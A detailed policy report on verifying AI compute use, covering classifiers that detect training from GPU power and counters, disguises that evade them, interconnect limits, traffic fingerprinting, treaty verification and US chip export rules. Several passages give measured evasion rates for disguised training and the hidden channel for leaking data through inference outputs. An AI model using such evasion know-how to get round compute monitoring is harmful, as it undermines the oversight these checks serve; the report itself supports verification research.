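When many chips train a model together, they repeatedly process their shares of a batch at the same time, then exchange results while their arithmetic units wait. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, model this as a cycle of about one second, with power roughly 30% lower during the exchange. Network traffic is also repetitive. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) counts 202 group exchanges per GPU in one training step of Llama 8B, but only 15 distinct kinds. Traffic inside a single server may be less informative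 because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, operators also split models across a server's chips for inference.

Some simple measures cannot separate training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 deliberately awkward non-training set-ups on an H100 and calculated how many operations each performed per byte of memory traffic. About 35% fell within the training range. Prefill could match training almost exactly, though decode did not. A classifier therefore has to use how the readings change over time.

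### Readings from the chip itself

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine built-in counters, which measure how busy the GPU and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and from the host computer. Reading them once a second doesn't noticeably slow the chip or reveal a model's weights or data. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre GPU. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as simulations, cryptocurrency mining and idling.

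They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, including averages, variability and signs of regular repetition. A random forest then classified each window by taking a vote among 400 decision trees. On runs that were not used to build it, it classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the windows recorded during training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training. Five-second windows worked almost as well.

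The researchers also disguised training as other work, using 20 families of disguise. To test the classifier on a new kind of disguise, they trained it on all the families but one and tested it on the one left out. Its average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier's inner workings. Detection was below 90% for five families, and 42.6% for the most effective one. An operator hiding training would choose the most effective disguise, so the lowest rate matters more than the average. But frontier training needs thousands of GPUs, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several, though the largest set-up tested had eight.

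Rahman and Tajdari's case that training is hard to hide depends on the extra energy that the backward pass uses. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how much a verifier could learn from total energy alone. The operator controls the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, which all affect the energy per operation. From measurements on A100s, they calculated that in the worst case a power trace could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most work the chip could do in the declared format. In practice, they hid at least 0.41 times that amount. The bound fell to 0.059 when the verifier had much more information and could, for example, re-run the declared work. Total energy is therefore weak evidence by itself, and the classifiers depend mostly on its pattern over time.

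### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped their external probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current about 10 million times a second. Their 930 traces, each five seconds long, covered 17 open models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. A slower instrument would have worked nearly as well, since keeping only one reading in 256 lowered the accuracy to 95%.

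The inference in these recordings consisted only of forward passes like those in prefill. Prefill is the phase of inference most like training, so the test was demanding in that respect. But the recordings don't include decode, where reasoning models spend most of their running time.

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of disguised training. For three of the four disguises, the classifier caught at least 99% of the traces even though it had not been trained on that disguise. For the fourth, it caught 48% to 88%, depending on the model. An extra test for the optimiser's dip raised this to at least 98%, but they designed that test with this disguise in mind, so the result is weaker evidence about new disguises. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% in the cases they measured.

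Both classifiers learn from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests an alternative on an H200 that needs no such examples. The operator declares what the GPU will run, the verifier records the GPU's current during that work, and the monitor later flags anything that looks different. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training. Over a day of testing, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only half an hour of that time.

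This method depends heavily on the recordings. When Kimpson left out some of the declared work, the monitor usually raised constant alarms, which a verifier would notice. But some flaws in the recordings made it miss all 188 episodes without raising any alarms. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recordings and regularly run known training to check that the monitor responds. A recording from a single day is also too narrow. In one check, it led the monitor to flag 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

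### Site meters and test tasks

A power meter on a whole data centre would be easier to install than a probe on every GPU. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues simulated such a meter and looked for the one-second rhythm of synchronised training, allowing for changes in its speed. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their method found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. They simulated inference with their own model of server behaviour, which they had not checked against a real site, so the false-alarm rate is uncertain.

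*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests a different approach for cases where the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor its host computer. The verifier sends the GPU small tasks and times the answers. In one test, the researchers stored a 60 GB block of random data in an H100's memory and requested calculations on it at unpredictable times. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer if the block had moved to the host's slower memory. A model with 72 billion parameters needed so much space that it pushed part of the block out, causing a detectable delay.

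Such a test shows that a GPU is busy, but not whether it is training. The competing work in these tests was running language models. Monfared and colleagues did not measure rates of false alarms or missed cases. The method could help a verifier check that a supposedly idle chip really is idle.

### How many alarms would be real?

A classifier can be highly accurate and still raise mostly false alarms, if few chips are training. Suppose a regulator monitors 100,000 chips, of which 1% are training, and the classifier has the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured. It flags 989 of the 1,000 chips that are training. It also flags 3.06% of the other 99,000, or about 3,030 chips. Only about one alarm in four is real. The general formula is:

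Share of alarms that are real = (r × p) ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of chips that are training, r is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the share of other chips that it wrongly flags. In Rahman and Tajdari's own data, most runs were training, so 97.4% of the classifier's alarms were correct.

Repeated readings can help a lot if the monitor combines them sensibly. If every flagged 30-second window counted as an alarm, each chip that wasn't training would set off about 88 false alarms a day. The monitor could instead wait until several readings in a row look like training before raising an alarm. The table shows the share of alarms that would be real under such a rule, assuming that errors in successive readings are independent.

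| Chips that are training | One reading | Two in a row | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 51% | 97% |
| 1% | 25% | 91% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 78% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If a chip runs an unusual kind of inference that looks like training, it will probably still look like training 30 seconds later. Suppose a tenth of the false alarms in the example come from such chips. The classifier would then wrongly flag about 300 chips every time, so roughly a quarter of the alarms would be false however many readings the monitor requires.

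Servers that do only prefill are a likely source of such errors. Kimpson and colleagues warn that these servers, and others that process large batches offline, may have a regular cycle like that of training. Operators who use separate chips for prefill and decode, such as the two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950, would have more prefill-only servers.

Kimpson and colleagues also worked out how a site meter could combine evidence over time. They compared the score of each five-minute window with the scores of 5,000 simulated windows from a site whose main job was inference. If p is the share of simulated windows that scored at least as high, the monitor multiplies its running total by 1 ÷ (2√p), and it raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 multiplies the total by about 35, so two such windows are enough to raise the alarm. An average window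 (p = 0.5) multiplies it by 0.7. This rule keeps the chance of a false alarm at about one in 1,000 for as long as the monitor runs, but again only if errors are independent.

The most effective disguise tested hid training in 73% of individual windows, but the monitor still detected 87% of the runs over a full day. It would probably never have detected most of the others, because their windows looked so much like inference that the total did not tend to grow. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the computation needed to train an equally good model by 93%.

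### Who controls the readings?

A classifier's accuracy means little if someone can alter its input. Tampering is less of a problem when a cloud company monitors its customers, because the company controls the computers that read the counters, but it is a serious problem when a regulator or a foreign government monitors the owner of the chips, who could report false readings.

Rahman and Tajdari say that to rely on built-in counters in that case, a regulator would need chips whose counters the owner cannot alter, a signed connection to carry the readings, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by Kimpson and colleagues, notes that the hardware and firmware for this do not yet exist. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes resistance to tampering by well-resourced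 attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem. It adds that the mechanisms must work with many chip designs and network layouts, which will be harder as companies bring out more types of inference chip.

An external probe or meter does not rely on the owner's software, but the verifier needs physical access to install it and a way to stop the owner from tampering with it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that probes on individual GPUs would probably also require inspectors continuously on site. Some data centres may install equipment that smooths their power draw to protect the electricity grid, which would weaken the signal at the site's meter even if the operator was not trying to hide anything.

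### Chips and workloads nobody has tested

None of these five studies reports a test with RL rollouts, TPUs or an inference-only accelerator.

| Study | Hardware | Inference it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine NVIDIA GPU models, up to eight GPUs at once | Language, image and speech models |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | One NVIDIA H200 | Forward passes without decode |
| Kimpson | One NVIDIA H200 | Prefill and decode on one very small model |
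| Kimpson and colleagues (site meter) | Simulated data centre | Simulated serving of users |
| Monfared and colleagues | NVIDIA T4 and H100 | Language models running beside the test tasks |

There is good evidence that a classifier can classify workloads on an NVIDIA GPU model it wasn't trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari trained theirs on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, accuracy on undisguised workloads was at least 99.4% every time. But the ninth GPU ran the same general kinds of workload as the others and provided the same counters.

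A change of workload or measuring equipment can reduce a classifier's accuracy more than a change of chip. Kimpson took two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp and tested them on new recordings from the same GPU model. The first, which had learned from disguised training as well as ordinary examples, labelled all the declared prefill as training. The second, which had learned only from ordinary examples, mislabelled 2.4% of the prefill but completely missed the best-hidden training run. Kimpson used a different sampling rate and a much smaller AI model than Gargiulo and Kulp, so it's unclear which difference caused the errors.

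Switching to another company's chips would change even more. Rahman and Tajdari list AMD and Huawei GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's accelerators as future work. Each needs its own set of readings, and the signs of training may look different. For example, the optimiser's dip lasts as long as the chip takes to move the optimiser's data through memory. OpenAI's Jalapeño has more than twice the bandwidth of the TPU 8t, so the dip should be less than half as long for the same share of a model. Monfared and colleagues' 60 GB test block would not fit on a Groq LPU, which has 0.5 GB of memory.

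This gap in the evidence matters less for the most specialised chips. Training on LPUs is impractical, and Taalas's chips cannot change their main weights, so an inspector learns more from identifying the hardware than from classifying its workload. Classification matters most for chips such as the TPU 8i, which operators can use for both training and inference.

RL can make training harder to identify from power use, even on ordinary GPUs. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that pre-training the Olmo 3 models drew 620 to 649 W per GPU. During RL, the GPUs generating rollouts drew about 600 W, while those updating the weights drew only 130 to 220 W because new rollouts arrived too slowly to keep them busy. A classifier that associates training with high, steady power could get both groups wrong. The version of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier designed for real use ignores absolute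 power when it separates training from inference, which should help, but waiting for rollouts could also disturb the regular rhythm it relies on. Operators may also change the power pattern for ordinary reasons. For example, *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) tests separate clock speeds for generating rollouts and updating weights to save energy.

When the same GPUs alternate between rollouts and updates, a monitor should still find the updates if it watches for long enough. In a test described in *RollPacker* (2025), rollouts took about 70% of each RL step. If updates filled the rest, one reading at a random moment would have a 30% chance of catching an update, and ten such readings would have a 97% chance of catching at least one. Watching for longer doesn't help when the two jobs run on separate machines and the monitor covers only those doing rollouts.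 Mellum2's developers split their H200 servers into a small group for updates and a larger group for rollouts, and the split stayed fixed for the whole run, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026). A monitor on the larger group would never see an update.

### Wrong labels and irrelevant labels

Developers can make a classifier less likely to mislabel prefill as training by using more varied examples, better features or faster sensors. A rollout, however, is inference, so labelling it that way is correct but doesn't tell the monitor whether the work contributes to training. *Jet-RL* (2026) notes that rollouts typically run on vLLM or SGLang, which are standard programs for running models. A rollout differs from an answer to a customer in what happens to it afterwards, so better sensors would only make the classifier more certain that the chip is running inference.

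How much this matters depends on the rule. If the rule banned training altogether, a single GPU correctly labelled as training would reveal the violation. If the rule limited how much computation could go into a model, even a perfect classifier would miss the contribution of most of the GPUs in an RL run like Beam's. If the rollouts came from a separate data centre, a monitor there would detect no training.

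A "training" label can also be irrelevant. Kimpson's monitor flagged a run that discarded every weight update, so the model never changed. Rahman and Tajdari's examples of training include small image classifiers that no compute threshold would cover. A regulator can't learn from the label how large the model is or whether the operator has permission to train it.

Sensors might be able to identify RL rollouts as a separate category because new weights arrive frequently. In the Mellum2 run, the inference servers also recomputed their caches of earlier text after every update, which would add a burst of work similar to prefill. Nobody appears to have tested whether a classifier can detect this pattern, and detecting it would not reveal the production of synthetic training data. To count that work, a monitor would have to find out where the text goes, which power readings cannot show.

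## Can a data centre prove that it only runs inference?

A data centre could probably prove that its chips are not part of a large training run. Proving that they did only the inference their owner declared would be harder, and the equipment for this so far exists only as designs and prototypes. Neither proof would show what happens to the text that leaves the site.

These proofs matter most for an agreement that restricts training and permits inference. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty of this kind, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, but would let countries keep running the models they already have. Owners would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100s and accept continuous checks on its use. The draft's definition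 of an AI chip includes specialised inference chips. By its measure of computing power, 27 Groq LPUs would exceed the 16-H100 threshold, and a full rack has 256.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: checking that declared work is what the operator says it is, and checking that nobody does undeclared work at known or hidden sites. The paper describes six layers of verification: security features in chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A fully developed layer could verify compliance by itself, but operators could probably get around the three technical layers until research on them advances. The University of Oxford's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that countries could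 verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

The table compares five technical methods for checking a single site. The times are estimates that Scher and Thiergart made in 2024.

| Method | What it measures | What the verifier must trust | Readiness | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Number, type and location of chips | Inspectors and cameras | Under 1 year | Inspectors enter the site |
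| Connection limits | Data rate between groups of chips | Network equipment, and the absence of hidden links | Under 2 years | Low, with no access to code |
| Recorded traffic | Fingerprints of data entering and leaving | The absence of other links to the outside | Design not yet tested in hardware | Low until the verifier asks for the data |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared work gives the declared output | A data centre that both sides trust | 1–5 years | Weights, code and user data enter that data centre |
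| Metering in hardware | Each chip's operations or memory contents | The meter and its tamper-proof case | 2–5 years | Depends on what the meter reports |

### Counting the chips

Inspectors would compare the chips' serial numbers with a register and install cameras to check that nobody adds, removes or swaps any. Under the draft treaty, countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible now, though it takes a lot of labour.

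Inspectors can use an inventory of a site's chips to calculate the most training it could do. The draft estimates that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors can largely ignore sites below that size. But 10,000 H100s could perform up to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days at 16-bit precision, which is 26 times the limit, so a site that large needs further checks.

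### Slowing the links between chips

Groups of chips training a model together exchange far more data than groups running inference separately, which only receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a site into "pods", with fast connections inside each pod and very slow connections to anything outside it.

Their worked example uses Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, and pods of 128 H100s. In a simple form of distributed training, each pod sends and receives one 16-bit number per weight after every batch. This is about 810 GB every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second in each direction. During inference, a pod reads about 40,000 tokens per second, which takes 85 KB per second at 17 bits per token. This form of training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

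Newer training methods narrow this gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that pods could exchange data 100 times less often and compress it 100-fold, which would reduce the bandwidth they need to 13.1 MB per second. They suggest a limit of 125 KB per second, which would leave enough bandwidth for text and slow this more efficient training about 100-fold. Loading Llama's weights into a pod at that speed would take 75 days, so operators would also need a switch that opens a fast link, perhaps once every 48 hours.

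Such a limit would also obstruct reinforcement learning (RL). The 397-billion-parameter model described earlier went through 1,000 updates in about five days. If its samplers had to wait 48 hours for each new set of weights, those updates would take five and a half years. A developer could update the samplers less often or send them smaller changes, but training would probably be less efficient. The rollouts are text and could leave the pod normally.

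Each pod must also be too small to do much forbidden training by itself. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 128 H100s would take about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP. Some inference systems are much larger, such as the TPU 8i pod, whose 1,024 active chips would take about 11 days at a tenth of their peak FP4 speed. Inspectors could require Google to split the pod, but it would lose some of the fast communication Google designed it for. Operators that use separate chips for prefill and decode would also have to put both kinds in the same pod, because the caches that pass between them are far larger than text.

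Connection limits have some experimental support. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports tests on AI accelerators in which bandwidth limits distinguished training from inference, and notes that Amodo, a hardware company, has built a prototype limiter. Ansari is more sceptical, because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. The limits could also prevent a site from generating images and video, which need more bandwidth than text.

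### Recording traffic and re-running the work

A verifier can check declared inference more directly by re-running some of it, which requires a record that the operator cannot change later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would compute hashes of the traffic, which are short fingerprints that don't reveal the data, and send only these to the verifier. The operator would keep the data. Later, the verifier would choose some hashes at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility. Computers there would run the model again and check that the recorded input produces the recorded output.

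Checking a small sample is enough to catch widespread misreporting. If a fraction *p* of the records are false and the verifier checks *k* of them:

Chance of finding a false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the site handles. The design also does not need a processor that both sides trust. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that only hashes leave the device.

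Re-running inference is complicated because the same input can produce different outputs. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, and chips round numbers differently depending on which requests they process together. A verifier can reproduce the random choices by using the same starting number, or seed, but has to tolerate small differences from rounding. An operator could use this tolerance to hide information in ordinary answers.

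*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) develops ways to estimate the legitimate differences and tests them on open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. From its results, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that about 0.1 bits of hidden information per token could escape detection. This is less than 1% of what a token can carry, but a site with 200,000 busy GPUs could still leak a terabyte in under three days. Recent work has made inference exactly repeatable under fixed conditions, which could remove most of this hidden capacity.

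*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that recomputation could make the hidden capacity too small for a developer to export undeclared rollouts. It also proposes wiping the chips' memory every few minutes to erase newly trained weights before anyone can copy them to inference servers. It estimates that these measures might take about a year to implement and that developers would need at least another year to work around them, unless AI greatly sped up their research.

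Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested their device in hardware. The device would help detect results leaving the site, but not computation whose results stay inside. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a broader system that would link each forward pass to the hardware that performed it and the time it ran.

Recorded traffic could also give clues about what the inference was for. For example, 16 attempts at the same programming task might be training rollouts, although ordinary customers also sample repeatedly. Looking for these clues would require analysing users' conversations, which is far more intrusive than checking that the model produced the responses. The secure facility could limit the intrusion by reporting only whether the traffic complied with the rules.

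### Accounting for the chips' capacity

Even if all the declared work is genuine, the chips may have done something else as well. Compute accounting compares the verified work with everything the chips could have done:

Unexplained compute = chips × peak speed × time − verified compute

The site passes if the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run. An inference site would find this difficult, because decode leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. If the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example spent the month on decode at 5% of their peak speed, about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP would remain unexplained, enough for 24 training runs at the draft treaty's limit. The operator would have to account for 96% of the chips' peak capacity to bring the remainder below that limit.

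A verifier would therefore need evidence that the spare arithmetic capacity really was idle, and sensors could supply some of it. Kimpson's monitor also caught training that ran beside declared inference on the same GPU, using its spare capacity. But if the recordings of declared work contained a small amount of training, the monitor could miss this kind of hidden training while still recognising ordinary training. A verifier who tested it only with ordinary training would not notice the fault.

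Accounting should be easier for chips with less spare arithmetic capacity, such as the Groq LPU, because decode could use a much larger share of their capacity.

Hardware meters could also record what each chip does. NVIDIA designed the H100's counters for debugging, not to resist tampering, but Ansari describes two stronger designs. One spreads thousands of small circuits across the chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. The circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100's area. The other design, called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), puts a separate processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof case, where it monitors the chip's instructions and data. Counting operations would not distinguish training from inference, but the FlexHEG processor could also compare the chip's memory with the declared work.

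Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a FlexHEG device for existing chips in less than two years. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

Rival countries would also have to trust the device. In *Part III* of a report on FlexHEG, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that each bloc could build its own processor for the device, which would lock if the processors' outputs differed. They also propose examining one in every 1,000 finished devices in detail. If someone had sabotaged 1,000 devices, this would have a 63% chance of catching at least one.

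### What would inference-only chips change?

Scher and Thiergart suggest that manufacturers could make chips that are efficient at inference but very inefficient at training. An inspector could then learn most of what matters by identifying and counting the chips, without seeing any code or user data. They estimate that this would take one to four years, because developers could repurpose some existing inference chips for training.

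Taalas chips and LPUs would by themselves give an inspector good assurance that a site only runs inference, but LPUs normally share a site with GPUs, which would still need all the other checks. TPU 8i chips would give much less assurance, because they can train models.

Physical limits on the chips would also last longer than limits on their connections. A country that left the agreement could restore fast connections by changing its network equipment and start training on its GPUs. If its chips could not train at scale, it would first have to obtain different ones, which would give other countries more time to respond. The draft treaty allows existing chips to remain in use, and acknowledges the concern that this leaves little time to stop a country from breaking out. It also restricts the design of more efficient AI chips, so a programme to develop inference-only chips might need an exception.

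### What would a "no training here" certificate establish?

The table considers a site that has slow links between pods and whose operator lets inspectors re-run samples and account for the chips' capacity.

| Activity at the site | Effect of slow links | What the other checks would show |
|---|---|---|
| Training across many pods | About 100 times slower | Unexplained chip use |
| Training inside one pod | Little or none | Unexplained chip use |
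| Rollouts for RL elsewhere | Delays new weights | Genuine inference |
| Synthetic training data | Little or none | Genuine inference |
| AI agents doing research | Little or none | Genuine inference |

If the checks worked as intended, a certificate would be good evidence against the first two activities. It would not rule out the other three, because they are inference. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of compute between training and inference among the things verifiers could check now or soon. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that knowing this split alone would not be enough to prevent covert AI development.

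Certificates are more useful when they cover every large site. Rollouts and synthetic data cannot change a model until someone trains on them. If all large groups of chips were at sites certified as inference-only, a developer would have nowhere to do that training at scale. The main weakness would then be hidden sites.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that, as violations require fewer chips, the first part of enforcement to fail is finding hidden sites. It cites an estimate that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. If a certified site supplied the rollouts for an RL run like Beam's, the hidden site would need only the 1,920 GPUs that updated the weights, probably too few for satellites to find reliably. Slow links would make this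 harder by delaying new weights but would do little to stop a certified site from supplying synthetic data.

AI agents can do research that advances AI even if the site does no training. The draft treaty would restrict research that makes training much more efficient, whether people or AI systems do it. But it acknowledges that checking for dangerous inference is much harder than checking for new training. It describes the problem as manageable because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to contribute much to such research. That assumption is much weaker now that a model has disproved a long-standing mathematical conjecture.

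Staff may know things that technical checks cannot establish, such as who receives a site's output and what they use it for. The whistleblower programmes and interviews that Baker and colleagues describe could reveal this with little new technology. How well these methods would work depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal they are to the operator and how well they can lie.

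## Do export rules catch inference chips?

US export rules catch most of the powerful chips built for inference, because the rules depend on what a chip can do, not on how its owner uses it. But their main measure is arithmetic speed, so they underweight chips whose strength is fast memory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. These export rules therefore apply before a chip reaches a data centre, where a sensor or an inspector could check its workload.

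### Total processing performance

BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the calculation:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate rate (trillions per second) × bit length

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition. Data sheets count it as two operations, so TPP is the advertised peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each operand. NVIDIA's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,832. At 16 bits it runs half as fast, so the TPP is the same. When a chip's formats give different values, its TPP is the highest of them.

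The TPP formula gives 9,600 for the Groq 3 LPU (1,200 trillion 8-bit operations per second) and 40,400 for Google's TPU 8i (10,100 trillion 4-bit operations per second). Unlike the legal training thresholds, TPP gives a 4-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit one.

The TPP formula doesn't include memory. NVIDIA's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, although its memory bandwidth is 4.8 TB per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. The extra bandwidth mainly helps with decode.

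The present thresholds date from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the 2022 rules. A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Lower TPP thresholds apply to chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to Mondaq, the revision was meant to cover chips useful for training advanced AI with potential military applications.

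### The H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market, to fall just below the export thresholds. The rules cover chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more if their performance density is at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their density is at least 3.2. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just under the first TPP threshold, and its density of about 2.9 is just under the density threshold for the second group.

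The H20 has slow arithmetic but 4 TB per second of memory bandwidth, more than the H100. With 8-bit weights, it needs to process about 37 tokens each time it reads the weights to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with about 295 for the H100. The H20 is therefore poorly suited to training but well suited to decode, including the long rollouts described earlier.

In April 2025 NVIDIA told investors that the US government now required a licence to export the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government had recognised that TPP missed something important, but it acted through a notice to the company and left the published TPP thresholds unchanged. It said the reason was the risk that the chips would be used in a Chinese supercomputer, and did not mention inference.

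The restriction lasted only until July 2025, when the US government said it would grant licences for the H20. In August it asked for 15% of the revenue in return. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump agreed to let NVIDIA sell the H200 to China, with a 25% share for the US government. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026) puts the H200 at around six times the H20's power, which is close to the ratio of their TPPs. The gain for decode is much smaller because the H200 has only 1.2 times the H20's memory bandwidth.

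### The January 2026 rule

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into regulations. Previously BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence to export such chips to China. It now decides case by case if a chip passes two tests:

TPP < 21,000

Total DRAM bandwidth < 6,500 GB per second

DRAM is the most common kind of computer memory, and HBM is a stacked form of it. The H200 passes both tests, as does AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of 20,919. NVIDIA's B200 fails, with a TPP of 36,000.

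The second test covers inference better, because a designer can no longer qualify by cutting arithmetic and adding HBM without limit. But it leaves out SRAM. BIS defines total DRAM bandwidth as the rate at which data moves between the processor and DRAM chips, whether or not they share a package. The Groq LPU's bandwidth of 150,000 GB per second is 23 times the limit, but it does not count because it comes from SRAM inside the processor. The DDR5 memory in an LPU rack might count, but it is far slower.

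On these two tests, the LPU qualifies for case-by-case review. Applicants must also give BIS the chip's interconnect bandwidth, the amount of DRAM in its package and its peak power consumption. An official could not tell from any of these figures how fast the SRAM is.

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee a licence. The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from them. The total TPP of a product sent to China may not exceed half of the total shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory must check the specifications of each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen its remote users.

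It is also unclear whether a chip as new as the LPU can benefit from the policy. The rule's summary limits the policy to chips on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule in January 2026, two months before NVIDIA presented its Groq products. The amended regulations don't repeat that condition and only require the exporter to state how many units it has shipped to American customers.

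So far, few of these chips seem to have reached China. BusinessToday's *Nvidia Denies China AI Chip Rollout Report* says the US approved H200 sales to a limited group of companies in May, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and that deliveries had only recently begun by August. BIS has been less willing to approve exports to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned all the applications without action.

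### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since November 19, restricts this. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives, or will give, companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to advanced chips whose TPPs add up to more than 12 million.

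Exceeding the limit takes 758 H100s, which is a small cluster for frontier training. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would take about 15 months to finish the example run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. ChinaTalk notes that the limit is also low enough to cover large inference deployments.

Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips among linked sites. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which share workloads as a unified whole. This matters for inference because operators can spread it over many small sites more easily than training. The rule also applies when a site changes its use after the chips arrive, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data centre that starts renting chips to a Chinese company may therefore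 need a licence for hardware it already has.

**The rule mentions inference** in some passages but not in others. The summary says that the restrictions will make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models, and does not mention running them. The background section refers to computing power that could be used for "training or running" such models. However, the licence requirement depends on the amount of TPP, the customer and the supplier's knowledge, so a site used only for inference counts as much as one used for training.

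This is a change from earlier policy. A former authorisation for trusted data centres restricted where an operator could train the largest models, and for whom, but did not prohibit it from offering inference, according to the terms reproduced on CustomsMobile, a customs regulations website. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the November rule abolished that authorisation.

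The rule can also cover data centres whose customers, from any country, train models for a Chinese company or provide models to one, according to a passage quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Providing a model might include running it on the Chinese company's behalf, in which case the rule would cover some inference services even if no Chinese company rents a chip.

**The exemption for commercial recommender systems** is the only part of the rules that depends on the type of computing work. These systems rank, filter or suggest products and content, for example in online shops and video apps. A data centre needs no licence for computing that it provides exclusively for them, as long as the exporter files a report. WilmerHale notes that the exemption excludes any system that generates new content.

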